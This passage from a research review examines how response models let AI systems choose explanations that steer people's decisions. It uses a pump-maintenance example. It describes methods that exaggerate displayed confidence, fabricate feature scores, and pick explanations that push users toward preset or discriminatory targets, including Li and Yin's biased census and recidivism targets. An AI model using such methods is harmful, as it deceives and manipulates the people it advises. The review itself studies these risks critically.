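The distribution of weights came from the group without AI and predicted the decisions of an average member of that group with 67.3 percent accuracy. For each remaining worker, the researchers used half of the decisions, about 15, to estimate that person's shifts and tested the predictions on the other half. The table gives accuracy first and log loss in brackets. Log loss penalises a model for giving a low probability to what the person did. A perfect model scores 0 and a coin toss scores 0.69.

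| Predictor | Immediate assistance | Delayed recommendation | Explanation only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework of Li and colleagues | 80.0% (0.435) | 82.5% (0.413) | 71.5% (0.563) |
| Logistic regression | 75.3% (0.522) | 80.9% (0.446) | 72.8% (0.549) |
| XGBoost, which combines decision trees | 76.8% (0.533) | 81.2% (0.472) | 71.1% (0.617) |
| Neural network | 75.3% (0.656) | 77.7% (0.554) | 68.6% (0.606) |
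| Earlier model from the economics of risk | 73.9% (0.573) | not applicable | not applicable |

The framework did best with immediate and delayed recommendations. With explanations only, plain logistic regression was slightly better on both measures, although the framework scored higher on a third, F1. According to the paper's abstract, the framework outperforms the alternatives, but the evidence for this is weakest in the condition that isolates the effect of an explanation. The economic model, despite its basis in theory, also predicted less well than logistic regression.

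The framework also started with about 1,600 decisions that people made without AI, so it had to learn only how each new person's decisions shifted, while the standard predictors started from scratch for every worker. When Li and colleagues reduced the training data, the framework lost little accuracy and logistic regression lost a lot. Staying accurate with little data matters at a plant, where one engineer may produce only a few usable decisions a week. But part of this advantage may come from the extra data rather than the psychology, and a black-box model first trained on the same 1,600 decisions would have been a fairer comparison.

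A reviewer can learn more from the framework than from a black box. If δ_disagree is large for one engineer, she tends to give up her first answer when the system contradicts it. Like a high weight of advice, a large δ is not in itself a bias, so the plant could check whether those changes improve her decisions. With a black box, the reviewer can still enter different screens for the same case and compare the predicted decisions to see which explanation would change the engineer's mind, but not why.

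### Intuitive and reflective people

After the 30 cases, workers took the Cognitive Reflection Test, three short puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. Li and colleagues classed people with no correct answers as intuitive, those with one or two as moderately reflective and those with three as reflective. They then compared the estimated shifts across the three groups.

Immediate recommendations influenced reflective people more than either of the other groups, as did delayed recommendations that agreed with the person's first answer. When a delayed recommendation disagreed with that answer, the groups did not differ significantly. The researchers suggest that reflective people thought harder about the cases and noticed how accurate the AI was. Participants would have had to judge its accuracy from the cases themselves, since the experiment gave no feedback on the AI's performance.

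Highlighted features had the largest effect on intuitive people. The effect was significantly larger than it was on moderately reflective people, but not significantly larger than on reflective people. A system would therefore have little evidence for using puzzle scores to predict who will respond most to highlighting.

### Nudges and the cost of thinking

The idea of modelling assistance as a nudge comes from Callaway, Hardy and Griffiths, who set out an early version in *Optimal nudging* (2020). They assume that a person examines another fact only if it is likely to improve the decision enough to justify the effort, so some apparent biases are reasonable ways to save effort. A nudge makes certain facts easier to examine. For example, moving the temperature trend to the engineer's first screen saves her from opening three menus.

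To find the best nudge, a designer first models the decision as a series of mental steps, each requiring some effort. The designer then lists the permitted changes to the effort each step requires, chooses an objective and searches for the change that scores highest on it. The objective might be the probability of a particular action, the quality of the choice, or that quality minus the effort spent choosing. Callaway and colleagues note that the first objective favours changes that make the desired action look good or the alternatives look bad.

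They tested the third objective with 150 online participants in a game that showed which information people considered before choosing. Each round offered six options, and the payout from each depended on the colour of a ball drawn at random. Many payouts were hidden, and participants paid one point per click to uncover them. In every round, the software cut the total cost of uncovering payouts by six points. It used the model to choose the cuts in half the rounds and chose them at random in the others.

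Participants earned an average of 89.66 points per round with the model's cuts and 81.55 with random ones. Almost all of the gain came from better choices, which were worth 93.14 points instead of 85.54. Participants also spent about half a point less on clicks.

The software had two advantages over a monitoring system. It had access to the hidden payouts, so it could direct people towards facts that mattered, while the pump system can only estimate whether the bearing will fail. The game also recorded each step of a participant's search as a click. Callaway and colleagues acknowledge that in a workplace, a designer would have to infer those steps from behaviour.

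Li and colleagues kept the idea that assistance changes how people process information but dropped the effort of thinking from their model. Their δ measures how far the assistance moves a person and doesn't depend on how much effort the explanation takes to read.

### Simulating the reasoning

Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *Rules or Weights?*, reintroduce mental effort as a factor. Their model, CoXAM, simulates a person using an explanation to work out what an AI will predict. The explanation is either a list of weights, one for each feature, or a set of if-then rules drawn as a tree.

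The researchers first asked 24 students to think aloud as they used such explanations, and identified seven strategies. When given weights, some students multiplied each value by its weight and roughly added up the results. Others noted only which features were high and which prediction they pointed to. When given rules, students followed the branches of the tree. When students had to change one feature to reverse the AI's prediction, some repeated a change they had made before.

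CoXAM gives each simulated person a memory that fades and a choice of strategy:

value of a strategy = probability of a correct answer − γ × expected time

The number γ is the most accuracy the simulated person will give up to save one second. If γ is 0.01, the simulated person will accept a loss of up to two percentage points in accuracy to save two seconds. A small neural network learns by trial and error which strategy has the highest value.

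In the main study, 340 online participants predicted an AI's classifications of either wines or mushrooms. Participants given rules as a decision tree were right about mushrooms 78.7 percent of the time when they could see the tree and 63.9 percent when they had to remember it. For wines, they were right 74.8 and 63.9 percent of the time. For participants given weights instead, hiding the weights made no significant difference to accuracy. CoXAM reproduced average accuracy across 12 conditions with a typical error of 1.8 percentage points.

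CoXAM's record on individuals is harder to judge. Rawshan and colleagues tuned three numbers for each participant on the same 40 answers they used to score the model, so the scores don't measure how well it predicts new answers. The rival models were also weak. Eight of their 14 results were worse than the total log loss of 27.7 that comes from assigning a 50% probability to every answer. CoXAM scored between 18.9 and 21.5, where lower is better. The study also excluded 300 people who failed questions about the interface and explanations, and an employer can't exclude operators so easily.

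A reviewer can use CoXAM to find a possible reason why an explanation fails. If the simulated engineer makes a mistake because she forgets a threshold, the designer can keep the rule on the screen, and if the arithmetic is too hard for her, the designer can show fewer numbers. CoXAM predicts whether an engineer will understand the AI, but she may understand a recommendation perfectly and still reject it. Rawshan and colleagues left trust to future work.

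They also warn against replacing such models with language models that imitate people, because the reasons a language model gives may not be what produced its answer. Language models may also be poor stand-ins because they respond too strongly to nudges, as *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (2025) found using a version of the hidden-payout game. A simulated engineer who overreacts to every change of screen would make steering look more powerful than it is.

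### Why average effects mislead

The average effect of explanations can hide opposite effects, which is a reason to model individuals even though relying on the average would be simpler. *The effects of explanations on automation bias* (Vered, Livni and colleagues, 2023) tested several kinds of explanation in a game and a simulated radiology task. Explanations did not reduce automation bias and sometimes increased it, but people finished faster and were often more accurate.

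These findings are compatible. Suppose 80 percent of recommendations are right, and an explanation makes people 10 percentage points more likely to follow any recommendation. Overreliance rises by 10 points, but accuracy rises by 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6 points. If agreement instead rises by 2 points on right recommendations and 8 on wrong ones, accuracy stays the same. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found a result similar to the second case, in which explanations increased reliance, largely on wrong predictions, while accuracy hardly changed.

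In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues report experiments in which explanations reduced overreliance under some conditions. They argue that people weigh the effort of checking an AI against the benefit of being right. If checking the explanation takes as much work as doing the task, many people will accept the answer unchecked.

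Participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze, with suggestions from a simulated AI that was usually right 80 percent of the time. Some also saw the AI's proposed path highlighted, which went through a wall if the suggestion was wrong. In the first study, with 340 people, the highlighted path made no clear difference to overreliance in small and medium mazes but reduced it in the largest ones, where solving the maze alone took much more effort than following the path.

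How hard the explanation was to read also affected overreliance. People overrelied more when the same path appeared as a list of words ("left, up, right") than when it was highlighted, and about as much as people who saw no explanation. In an exploratory test with 15 participants, the line showing the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and no one followed a wrong suggestion.

Another study with 114 people varied the benefit by paying either 1 cent or 50 cents for each correct answer, and the larger bonus reduced overreliance. If an AI is wrong one time in five and checking always reveals the right answer, checking is worth an average of 10 cents per maze at the higher rate and 0.2 cents at the lower rate.

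A response model for the pump therefore needs to include how long an explanation takes to check, how serious a mistake would be, and whether the explanation can expose an error at all. Anyone can see when a line crosses a wall, but the engineer can't check "vibration added 30 points" against the state of the bearing.

The accuracy of the explanation also matters. *Fool Me Once?* (2024) found that explanations helped when the explanation and the AI's recommendation were both correct or both incorrect. When the recommendation was wrong, a correct explanation misled people into agreeing with the AI. A live system can't simply add this effect to its response model, because the correctness of its recommendation is still unknown when it chooses an explanation.

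Experience may also change how people respond to an explanation. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts*, marking the relevant area on a chest X-ray significantly improved the accuracy of internal and emergency physicians, but the improvement among radiologists was slight and not statistically significant. A model fitted to trainees might therefore overestimate how much a highlighted reading would help an engineer with 20 years at the plant.

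### Where prediction breaks

The most obvious problem is that predictions may not carry over to new tasks. Li and colleagues studied laypeople on a single problem with six features, and they leave open whether the framework works on more complex ones. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) concludes that different tasks may need different kinds of AI support. Even though CoXAM's two tasks were similar, its simulated users did better with rough arithmetic on the mushroom task and with general impressions on the wine task. A shift estimated from the engineer's decisions about pumps may not apply to compressors.

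The framework treats every decision separately, even though trust changes over time, so a false alarm on Monday has no effect on its prediction for Tuesday. In the immediate-assistance example, the engineer's δ was 0.5 and the recommendation led her to stop the pump. If a false alarm cuts δ to 0.2, the predicted probability of stopping falls from 57 to 46 percent, and the same screen no longer changes her decision. Vasconcelos and colleagues deliberately kept trust out of their experiments, for example by giving no feedback during the test phase, so their results don't show how checking changes as an operator sees the system succeed and fail.

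People may also work out that the system is modelling them. If the screen always shows temperature first because the engineer acts on it, she can no longer infer from its position that temperature mattered most. Once she notices, she may give temperature less weight or start looking for what the screen leaves out. Callaway and colleagues acknowledge that their method ignores this kind of reasoning about the designer's goal. *Nudges for Thinkers* objects more broadly to research that treats people as lazy and largely unaware of why they act. It argues that people actively determine their own behaviour.

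Knowing about a nudge doesn't always weaken it, so the engineer might keep responding to temperature even after she understands why it comes first. The experiments with diabetes cases and mazes can't settle this, because their explanations followed fixed rules and did not adapt to the person. An engineer who uses the same adaptive screen every day has far more chances to notice the pattern. Each time she changes how she responds, the model needs new data before it can predict her decisions reliably again.

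## Choosing the explanation

Once a response model can predict how the engineer will react to each screen, the system can choose a screen by calculation. The software lists the candidate explanations for a case, predicts her decision under each one, scores the candidates against the objective and shows the one with the highest score:

score of an explanation = sum over decisions of (predicted probability of the decision × value of the decision)

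The probabilities come from the response model, and the values come from whoever sets the objective.

Suppose the system recommends stopping the pump and can give one of three explanations. Explanation A lists the vibration, the temperature and the overdue service. Explanation B gives only the temperature. Explanation C gives the temperature, the normal discharge pressure and the work order for the new coupling. The response model predicts an 85 percent probability that the engineer will stop the pump after A, 60 percent after B and 35 percent after C.

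If the objective is agreement with the system, the score is simply the probability that she stops, so the software shows A. If the objective is correct decisions, it also needs to estimate how likely the stop is to be right, meaning that the bearing would otherwise fail within the week. With p for the probability that she stops and q for the probability that stopping is right:

chance of a correct decision = p × q + (1 − p) × (1 − q)

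When q is 70 percent, explanation A gives her a 0.85 × 0.7 + 0.15 × 0.3 = 64 percent chance of deciding correctly, the best of the three. If similar recommendations have been right only 40 percent of the time, perhaps because new couplings disturb the vibration readings, an AI that maximises agreement would still choose A, although she would then decide correctly only 43 percent of the time. An AI that maximises accuracy would choose C, which raises that to 53 percent.

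| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer stops the pump | 85% | 60% | 35% |
| Correct decisions if stopping is right 70% of the time | 64% | 54% | 44% |
| Correct decisions if stopping is right 40% of the time | 43% | 48% | 53% |
| Expected hours lost if stopping is right 70% of the time | 8.4 | 15.8 | 23.2 |
| Expected hours lost if stopping is right 40% of the time | 6.3 | 10.1 | 13.9 |

An employer who wants the fewest stops would pick C in both cases. The last two rows show another reasonable objective, losing as little production as possible, with an inspection counted as four hours and a seized pump as 48. A does best in both rows. An employer who counts correct decisions ignores this difference, and so at 40 percent would pick the explanation that leads to the most lost production.

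The accuracy objective never picks explanation B. When the recommendation is probably right (q above 50 percent), the chance of a correct decision rises with p, so the objective picks the most persuasive explanation, just as a system that only aims for agreement would. When q is below 50 percent, it picks the least persuasive one. To find out which objective a system uses, one therefore has to look at cases where its recommendation is probably wrong.

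The formula also undervalues explanations that help the engineer tell good recommendations from bad ones, because it assumes she is equally likely to stop a failing pump and a sound one. Suppose explanation D asks her to check the alignment of the new coupling, and after checking she stops 80 percent of failing pumps and 30 percent of sound ones. With q at 40 percent, she decides correctly 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 74 percent of the time. But she stops half of all pumps, so the formula scores D at 50 percent and the software shows C instead. Scoring D correctly would require a response model that predicts her decisions separately for failing and sound pumps, which requires past cases with known outcomes.

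### Adjusting the displayed confidence

*Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou, 2022) describes an early system of this kind. It adjusted a single number, the confidence that the AI displayed, so that people would give better final answers.

Participants answered questions with two options, such as which of two cities a photograph showed, by moving a pointer along a scale from one option to the other. They then saw the AI's answer on the same scale and could move their pointer. The "AI" answer was actually the average answer of earlier participants. Its confidence was roughly calibrated, so answers with 80 percent confidence were right about 80 percent of the time.

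In the data that the researchers used to build their response model, people changed their answer about half the time. The model therefore has two parts. One small neural network predicts whether a person will move the pointer, and another predicts how far. The researchers then searched for the two numbers, α and β, that would make the predicted final answers as accurate as possible:

displayed confidence = logistic(α × log-odds of the real confidence + β)

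When α is 1 and β is 0, the display shows the AI's real confidence. If β is 1 instead, the pump system's 62 percent (log-odds of 0.49) appears as logistic(1.49), or 82 percent. In the experiment, the best β was large, so even the AI's least certain answers looked fairly confident.

The researchers then recruited 50 new people for each of four tasks and assigned them at random to see the real or the adjusted confidence. The adjusted confidence improved accuracy in nearly all the tasks. When they repeated two of the tasks in the UK, it raised accuracy by 8.5 percentage points for dating paintings and 1.7 points for recognising cities. The improvement across both countries was statistically significant.

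Exaggeration helped because the AI was more accurate than the people it advised. It dated 90.1 percent of the paintings correctly, compared with 63.7 percent for people working alone, so almost anything that made people follow it more often would have improved their answers. In Vodrahalli and colleagues' simulations, the gain was 3.1 points when the advice was 85 percent accurate and 0.7 points when it was 75 percent accurate.

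Showing 82 percent when the system's estimate is 62 is fabrication, even if it leads to better decisions. The researchers acknowledge that their display can mislead people and say the method is not suitable for practical use. They also assumed that people would not change how they respond over time. Their participants got no feedback on individual questions, so they could not discover the exaggeration. But an engineer who saw "82 percent" every day would eventually notice that almost four in ten of those pumps kept running.

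### Steering towards a target decision

X-Selector, a system built by Fukuchi and Yamada (2024), in *User Decision Guidance with Selective Explanation Presentation from Explainable-AI*, leaves the AI's figures alone and chooses which explanations to display. It also adds a target, which is a decision that the software prefers for each case:

chosen explanations = the combination that minimises |predicted decision − target decision|

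Suppose the target is an order of 500 shares, and the response model predicts an order of 200 after one combination of explanations, 450 after another and 700 after a third. X-Selector shows the second combination because 450 is closest to the target, and overshooting counts as an error just as undershooting does.

Fukuchi and Yamada tested the system in a simulated stock market. Participants started with three million yen and traded one company's shares for 60 virtual days. Each day they looked at a price chart and entered a first order. They then saw an AI's forecast for the next five days, given as probabilities of a rise, a fall or little change, and could revise the order.

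Each day, the software could show or hide each of nine explanations, which gave it 2^9 = 512 combinations to choose from. Three were heatmaps, one for each possible forecast, showing which parts of the chart counted most towards it. The other six were sentences written by GPT-4V, a language model that can read images, with two supporting each forecast. These sentences are not faithful explanations, because GPT-4V did not make the forecasts and produced support for all three.

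The target came from a separate program that had learned by trial and error to maximise trading profits. Fukuchi and Yamada hid the target from participants to give them more autonomy, but this also prevented them from questioning it.

The researchers ran the simulation over two periods, one in which the AI's forecasts were right 75 percent of the time and one in which they were right 33 percent of the time, no better than guessing. They compared X-Selector with the simpler strategies of showing all nine explanations or only those for the most likely forecast. In the accurate period, participants with X-Selector followed the target more closely and ended with more money than those under either other strategy. In the inaccurate period, X-Selector brought people no closer to the target, and they earned less than those who saw all nine explanations.

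Fukuchi and Yamada suggest that people in the inaccurate period may have noticed that the AI was unreliable and stopped following it. But ignoring the guidance did not help them. How closely participants followed the target had almost no relation to how much money they ended with (a correlation of 0.05).

These results are preliminary. Only 39 people completed the accurate period with X-Selector, and 35 completed the inaccurate one. The researchers compared them with groups from an earlier experiment instead of randomly assigning people to X-Selector or the other strategies. Everyone in each period also traded the same shares on the same days, so one unusual price movement could affect the whole comparison. In the accurate period, X-Selector overtook the strategy of explaining the most likely forecast around day 16, when the price dropped sharply.

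The response model was also weak. Its predictions correlated at 0.43 with what people did, which accounts for about 18 percent of the variation. Part of that accuracy came from training on data from people who traded on those same days, which a live system would not have.

Choosing among many candidates magnifies the errors in a response model. Suppose each of 20 explanations makes the engineer stop the pump 60 percent of the time, and the system has recorded her response to each one 20 times. By chance alone, the best-looking explanation will seem to work nearly 80 percent of the time. The software will choose it and predict a large effect, but the explanation will still work only 60 percent of the time. The problem is worse with 512 combinations, so a plant should compare the effect of the chosen screens with that of screens picked at random.

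The same rule can control emphasis. *Should XAI Nudge Human Decisions with Explanation Biasing?* (2024) describes DynEmph, a related system that decides whether a robot should stress an explanation. The paper also points out that if the guidance worked perfectly, people would perform exactly as well as the program that sets the target. In the pump example, the engineer's decision would then make no use of anything she knows that the system doesn't, including what she knows about the coupling.

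*Optimising Human-AI Collaboration by Learning Convincing Explanations* (2023) presents Ardent, a system that learns while the person works. It ranks explanations by how strongly they seem to support a target action and shows them in that order as long as the person asks for more. Its first estimates can come from records of how the person responded to random explanations. After that, it has to balance showing the explanations that have worked best against trying others that might work better. Ardent learns slowly because it observes only the final decision. If the engineer reads three explanations and then stops the pump, the log doesn't record which of them convinced her.

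### Rewarding correct decisions

In *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*, Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026) criticise X-Selector and a similar system for steering people towards a target decision instead of clarifying what is true. They argue that this steering is why such systems have produced mixed results and have not improved people's independent judgement. Their method, HD-RL, trains a language model to write explanations that lead people to correct decisions.

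The researchers tested it on a task in which people judge whether a human or an AI wrote a short text. The human texts were Reddit posts from before the release of ChatGPT. For each post, a language model wrote an AI version of about the same length from a summary. The explanations were lists of hints about what to look for. They never stated a verdict, because the researchers wanted to avoid anchoring readers.

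Over four months, 2,452 volunteers made 21,263 decisions about whether a text was written by a human or an AI, with hints from three commercial language models. They were right 51.3 percent of the time, barely better than guessing, and recognised only 41.2 percent of the AI texts.

Shu and colleagues used these decisions to train a simulator that predicts how likely people are to answer "AI" after reading a text and its hints. On texts it was not trained on, the simulator predicted 71.0 percent of individual decisions correctly. A version without access to the hints predicted 60.8 percent correctly, so the hints influenced people in ways that the simulator could predict.

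The simulator then took the place of people while the language model learned to write better hints. For each text, the model wrote eight sets of hints, and each set earned a reward:

reward = 1 + ln(predicted probability of a correct decision), with a minimum of −5

Because the reward is logarithmic, improving misleading hints raises it most. Raising the probability of a correct decision from 10 to 20 percent adds 0.69 to the reward, while raising it from 80 to 90 percent adds only 0.12. Training made the model more likely to write hints like those that scored above their group's average. It also penalised long explanations and large departures from the original model's writing.

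To test the result, the researchers randomly assigned 693 new volunteers to four groups, each of which saw hints from a differently trained model. The table shows how often people were right, adjusted for differences between participants and texts.

| How the researchers trained the hints | All texts | AI texts | Human texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| HD-RL, with a simulator trained on real people | 63.7% | 60.7% | 66.6% |
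| Same method, with decisions from simulated people | 55.1% | 48.2% | 61.8% |
| Reward when the model's own verdict is correct | 54.6% | 48.1% | 61.0% |
| Preferences of another language model | 51.0% | 44.3% | 57.6% |

HD-RL beat the best alternative by more than 8 points. The second row suggests that the data from real people produced this gain. The participants simulated by a language model had been right 76.4 percent of the time, much more often than the people they stood in for.

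Every group received explanations, so the trial shows that HD-RL's hints were better than the other hints, but not how much better they were than no hints. It also doesn't directly show that people understood the task better, because nobody had to judge new texts without help afterwards.

The hints may have worked partly by giving away the answer through their wording. HD-RL's hint for one AI text directed readers to "carefully balanced disclaimers", and its hint for one human text pointed to awkward grammar. In the original data, people correctly identified 65.3 percent of AI texts when the hints used words typical of descriptions of AI writing, but only 37.3 percent when the hints used words associated with human writing. If HD-RL's model learned to judge each text and suggest its verdict through its choice of words, the method is closer to steering towards a target than its authors' criticism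 implies. In that case, stating the verdict openly might also have produced more correct answers. The model from the third row, which was trained to reach its own verdicts, was right 85.7 percent of the time.

HD-RL would be harder to apply to pumps, because its reward requires the correct answer to every training case. Shu and colleagues knew who had written each text, but no one can tell from the pump log whether a replaced bearing would have failed. Training only on cases with known outcomes would mean training mostly on pumps that she judged safe enough to leave running.

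The reward also doesn't depend on whether an explanation is faithful. If the engineer made better decisions when the screen wrongly gave discharge pressure as the main reason for stopping, the simulator would predict more correct decisions, and training would reinforce the false explanation. A designer could add a penalty for statements that contradict the calculation, but would first need a reliable way to detect them.

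### Explanations chosen for usefulness or relevance

*Effective Explanations Support Planning Under Uncertainty* (2026) compared its explanations with giving no explanation, which the HD-RL trial did not do. Participants navigated maps they could only partly see. A model of the listener rated each explanation as bad, medium or good based on how much it should help someone with that limited view.

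Explanations shortened people's paths by an average of 7.73 units compared with trials without them. Among the trials with explanations, each step up in the rating was associated with a path 3.65 units shorter, and people also judged the higher-rated explanations more helpful. This is the easiest case for choosing explanations, because the system and the listener have the same goal, a short path, and anyone can measure its length afterwards.

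A designer can also tailor explanations without predicting the decision. In *Selective Explanations*, Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2023) took a small sample of cases and asked people which parts of the explanations they considered relevant. A second model used these answers to predict what people would find relevant in new cases, and the display prioritized those parts.

The researchers ran two experiments, in which 118 and 161 people judged whether reviews were positive or negative. They found evidence that the selected explanations improved decisions and reduced overreliance on the AI when it was wrong. Some of the benefit seems to have come from letting participants give their own input, since those who did also rated the AI as more useful, although it meant more work for them.

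Choosing explanations by relevance doesn't require the software to favour one decision over another, but it can still reinforce a bias because people don't always know which information they need. An engineer who blames the new coupling may call the vibration irrelevant, and the software would then display the vibration reading less prominently, even though it is the reading most likely to change her mind.

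### Accuracy now or skill later

Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, chose between kinds of help rather than between explanations. For each question, their software could show nothing, an explanation alone, a recommendation with an explanation, or a button that revealed both on request. It could aim for correct answers now or for learning, measured by how well people later answered without help:

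reward = (1 − λ) × correct now + λ × correct later without help

The number λ sets how much weight the engineer's later accuracy without help gets relative to her accuracy now. Suppose she makes 80 percent of her decisions correctly when she sees a recommendation with an explanation, and scores 55 percent on a later test without help. With explanations alone, she gets 70 percent now and 65 percent later. If λ is 0, the recommendation with an explanation scores higher, at 0.80 to 0.70. If λ is 1, the explanation alone scores higher, at 0.65 to 0.55. At λ = 0.5, both score 0.675.

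In the experiments, people chose which of two sets of exercises better suited a fictional person. For example, Daniel wanted to become more flexible, so the set with pilates was better for him than the set with running. When the AI was wrong, it gave an explanation that was true but irrelevant, such as that running would make Daniel exercise as hard as he could.

The researchers first gave 142 people randomly chosen kinds of help and recorded their answers. An algorithm then used this record to estimate the value of each kind of help in 64 situations. The situations differed in the type of question, the person's knowledge, whether the AI was right, and the person's need for cognition, which is how inclined someone is to do mental work they could avoid. This method, called offline reinforcement learning, learns from a fixed record, so it avoids trying out risky kinds of help on people whose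 decisions matter.

Two experiments, with 316 and 964 people, compared the resulting rules with fixed ways of helping. In both, people made more correct decisions with the rule that aimed for accuracy than when they got a recommendation and explanation on every question. In the second experiment, the rule also beat explanations alone and help chosen at random. Some groups did better than the AI. In the first experiment, people with a high need for cognition were right 75 percent of the time with this rule, compared with 71.4 percent for the AI and 59 percent for people working alone.

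Learning was harder to improve. In the first experiment, people with a low need for cognition learned more under the rule that aimed for learning than under the one that aimed for accuracy, but they didn't learn significantly more than people who saw a recommendation and explanation every time. People with a high need for cognition learned about equally under all the rules. In the second experiment, the rule made no significant difference to learning in either group. Buçinca and colleagues think the second experiment may have given people too little practice, because it replaced some practice questions with test questions.

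The accuracy results depend on a set-up that the researchers acknowledge is unrealistic. They told the software whether the AI was right on each question, and the rule for accuracy often withheld help when the AI was wrong. Each question had only two options, so a system with that information could simply recommend the other one. A real monitoring system wouldn't know whether the AI was right. It would have to rely on its own uncertainty, and would sometimes hide a correct recommendation or show a wrong one.

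In the second experiment, people with a low need for cognition learned more from explanations alone than from explanations with recommendations, but they also showed more overreliance, following the AI more often when it was wrong. One possible reason is that they thought about the explanations and found the misleading ones plausible. An employer who measured only overreliance would reject explanations alone, even though these people learned more from them.

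Buçinca and colleagues argue that users, rather than managers, should choose such a system's objective. They also want users to decide which personal traits it may record, because a measure such as need for cognition could lead to unfair treatment at work.

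## Using the same methods against the decision maker

The rule for scoring explanations works for any target decision. Someone who wants operators to decide unfairly can keep the response model and the search for the best explanation, and change only the target. *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Li and Yin, 2024) tested a harmful target and a helpful one on the same four tasks.

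### One response model, two targets

In each task, people made a yes-or-no judgement with the help of an AI's recommendation and an explanation that gave every feature a score. In the census task, they judged whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, based on seven facts such as age, education and occupation. In the recidivism task, they judged whether a defendant would reoffend within two years. In the other two, they read a short text and judged whether it was biased or toxic.

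For each task, Li and Yin first collected 630 to 1,200 decisions from 42 to 80 people, who each judged 15 cases and saw SHAP scores, LIME scores or randomly altered versions of them. They then trained a small neural network to predict each decision from the case, the recommendation and the scores. Its accuracy in cross-validation was 65 percent for bias detection and 74 to 79 percent for the other tasks. The network had no information about individuals, so it predicted the same response for everyone who saw the same screen.

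The software then searched for the scores that this network predicted would make the target decision most likely. It had no access to the AI that the scores were supposed to explain. The scores only had to add up to a total that supported the AI's recommendation, so these explanations are fabricated whether the target decision is harmful or helpful.

For the pump, the faithful scores are +30 for vibration, +18 for temperature, +12 for the overdue service and −3 for pressure. They add up to +57, which supports stopping. False scores of +3, +2, +20 and −24 add up to +1, so they would also pass the test. An engineer who ignores service dates but trusts pressure readings might let the pump run after seeing them. If she knew that the scores should account for most of the system's 62 percent, she could see that these fall far short. But false scores can also have the right total. For example, swapping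 the scores for vibration and pressure would leave the total at +57.

The harmful target depended only on group membership. In the census task, it was "high income" for every man and "low income" for every woman. In the recidivism task, it was "will reoffend" for every black defendant and "will not reoffend" for every white one. In the bias task, the target was to call Democratic-leaning texts biased and Republican-leaning texts unbiased. In the toxicity task, it was to call texts toxic if they were directed at white people but not if they were directed at black people.

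The helpful target came from a statistical method that combines people's independent judgements with the AI's and was generally more accurate than either alone. When the combined answer contradicted the AI's recommendation, the software looked for scores that would lead people to reject the recommendation. This method had to estimate whether the AI was right, whereas Buçinca and colleagues had given their software that information.

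In the tests, 1,189 people each judged 15 cases with one kind of explanation. The table shows how many people saw each kind.

| Task | Accuracy of the AI | SHAP | LIME | Altered, harmful target | Altered, helpful target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census | 76% | 86 | 65 | 82 | 77 |
| Recidivism | 62% | 89 | 71 | 92 | 84 |
| Bias detection | 79% | 60 | 59 | 71 | 69 |
| Toxicity | 86% | 88 | 85 | 65 | 46 |

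### Effects on fairness and accuracy

Li and Yin measured fairness by comparing error rates between groups. In the recidivism task, a false positive is a participant's prediction that a defendant would reoffend when the defendant did not. Suppose participants make this mistake for 40 percent of the black defendants who did not reoffend and 25 percent of the white ones. The gap is 15 percentage points, and a gap of zero would be fair by this measure. A second measure compares false negatives in the same way.

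The harmful explanations led people to make less fair decisions than SHAP or LIME explanations did, although everyone saw the same recommendation for a given case. The gap in false positives was significantly wider in the census and recidivism tasks (p < 0.05) and marginally wider in the toxicity task (p < 0.1). The gap in false negatives was wider in the bias detection task (p < 0.01).

Li and Yin report a clear effect on at most one of the two measures in each task. Testing two measures in each of four tasks gave them eight chances to find a difference, and luck alone would produce at least one significant difference less than half the time. Their three significant results are hard to attribute to luck, but the evidence for an effect in any single task is weaker than the combined evidence from all four.

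The helpful explanations made people significantly more accurate in the census, recidivism and bias-detection tasks. They made no significant difference in the toxicity task, where people with SHAP or LIME explanations were already right more than 80 percent of the time. Li and Yin recruited the participants for the helpful explanations in a later round, so they had to adjust for differences such as age and education instead of relying on random assignment. They also didn't test showing people the combined answer, which might have raised accuracy just as much without any false scores.

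The response models behind these results were crude. The one for bias detection was wrong about a third of the time, yet the explanations chosen with it still changed decisions. None of the models was fitted to an individual, so the experiments don't show how much more a system could influence an engineer by learning that person's habits.

### Misleading explanations before response models

Five years earlier, researchers had to design such explanations largely by hand. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, asked 47 law students which facts a model should use to advise judges on bail. The students objected most to race and gender, and most wanted the model to consider earlier jail terms and missed court dates. The researchers then built a model that used race and gender and ignored the other two.

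Forty-one of these students saw either the model or one of three explanations of it, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What the students saw | Share who trusted the model |
|---|---|
| The model itself | 9.1% |
| Explanation with race, gender, jail terms and missed court dates | 10% |
| Explanation with none of these four | 70% |
| Explanation with jail terms and missed court dates only | 88% |

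These percentages are rough because each group had only about ten students, but the difference between the first two rows and the last two is large. The researchers had warned the students that the explanations showed correlations, not causes. In a follow-up, six other students could explore different explanations of the model, including how it treated people of different races, and only one of them trusted the model.

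All three explanations gave the same answer as the model in more than 97 percent of test cases, a measure researchers call fidelity. An explanation can have high fidelity without mentioning race because other facts about a defendant can stand in for it. Suppose a pump model relies on the supplier's name, and every pump from one supplier stands in the same hall. A rule that mentions only the hall would then have perfect fidelity but still be unfaithful, because it would misreport what the model uses.

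Lakkaraju and Bastani used a very simple response model. They assumed that people would trust a model if its explanation had high fidelity, included the facts they wanted and left out the facts they objected to. Li and Yin's network instead learned such a rule from people's decisions.

### Shaping choices with a learned model

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, had already shown that a learned model of choice can be used to shape behaviour. They trained a neural network to predict people's next choice from their earlier choices and the results. They then trained a second program, called the adversary, against this network to produce a target behaviour, and tested it on new people. The adversary gave no explanations but controlled the rewards, the order of events or the moves of another player, depending on the experiment.

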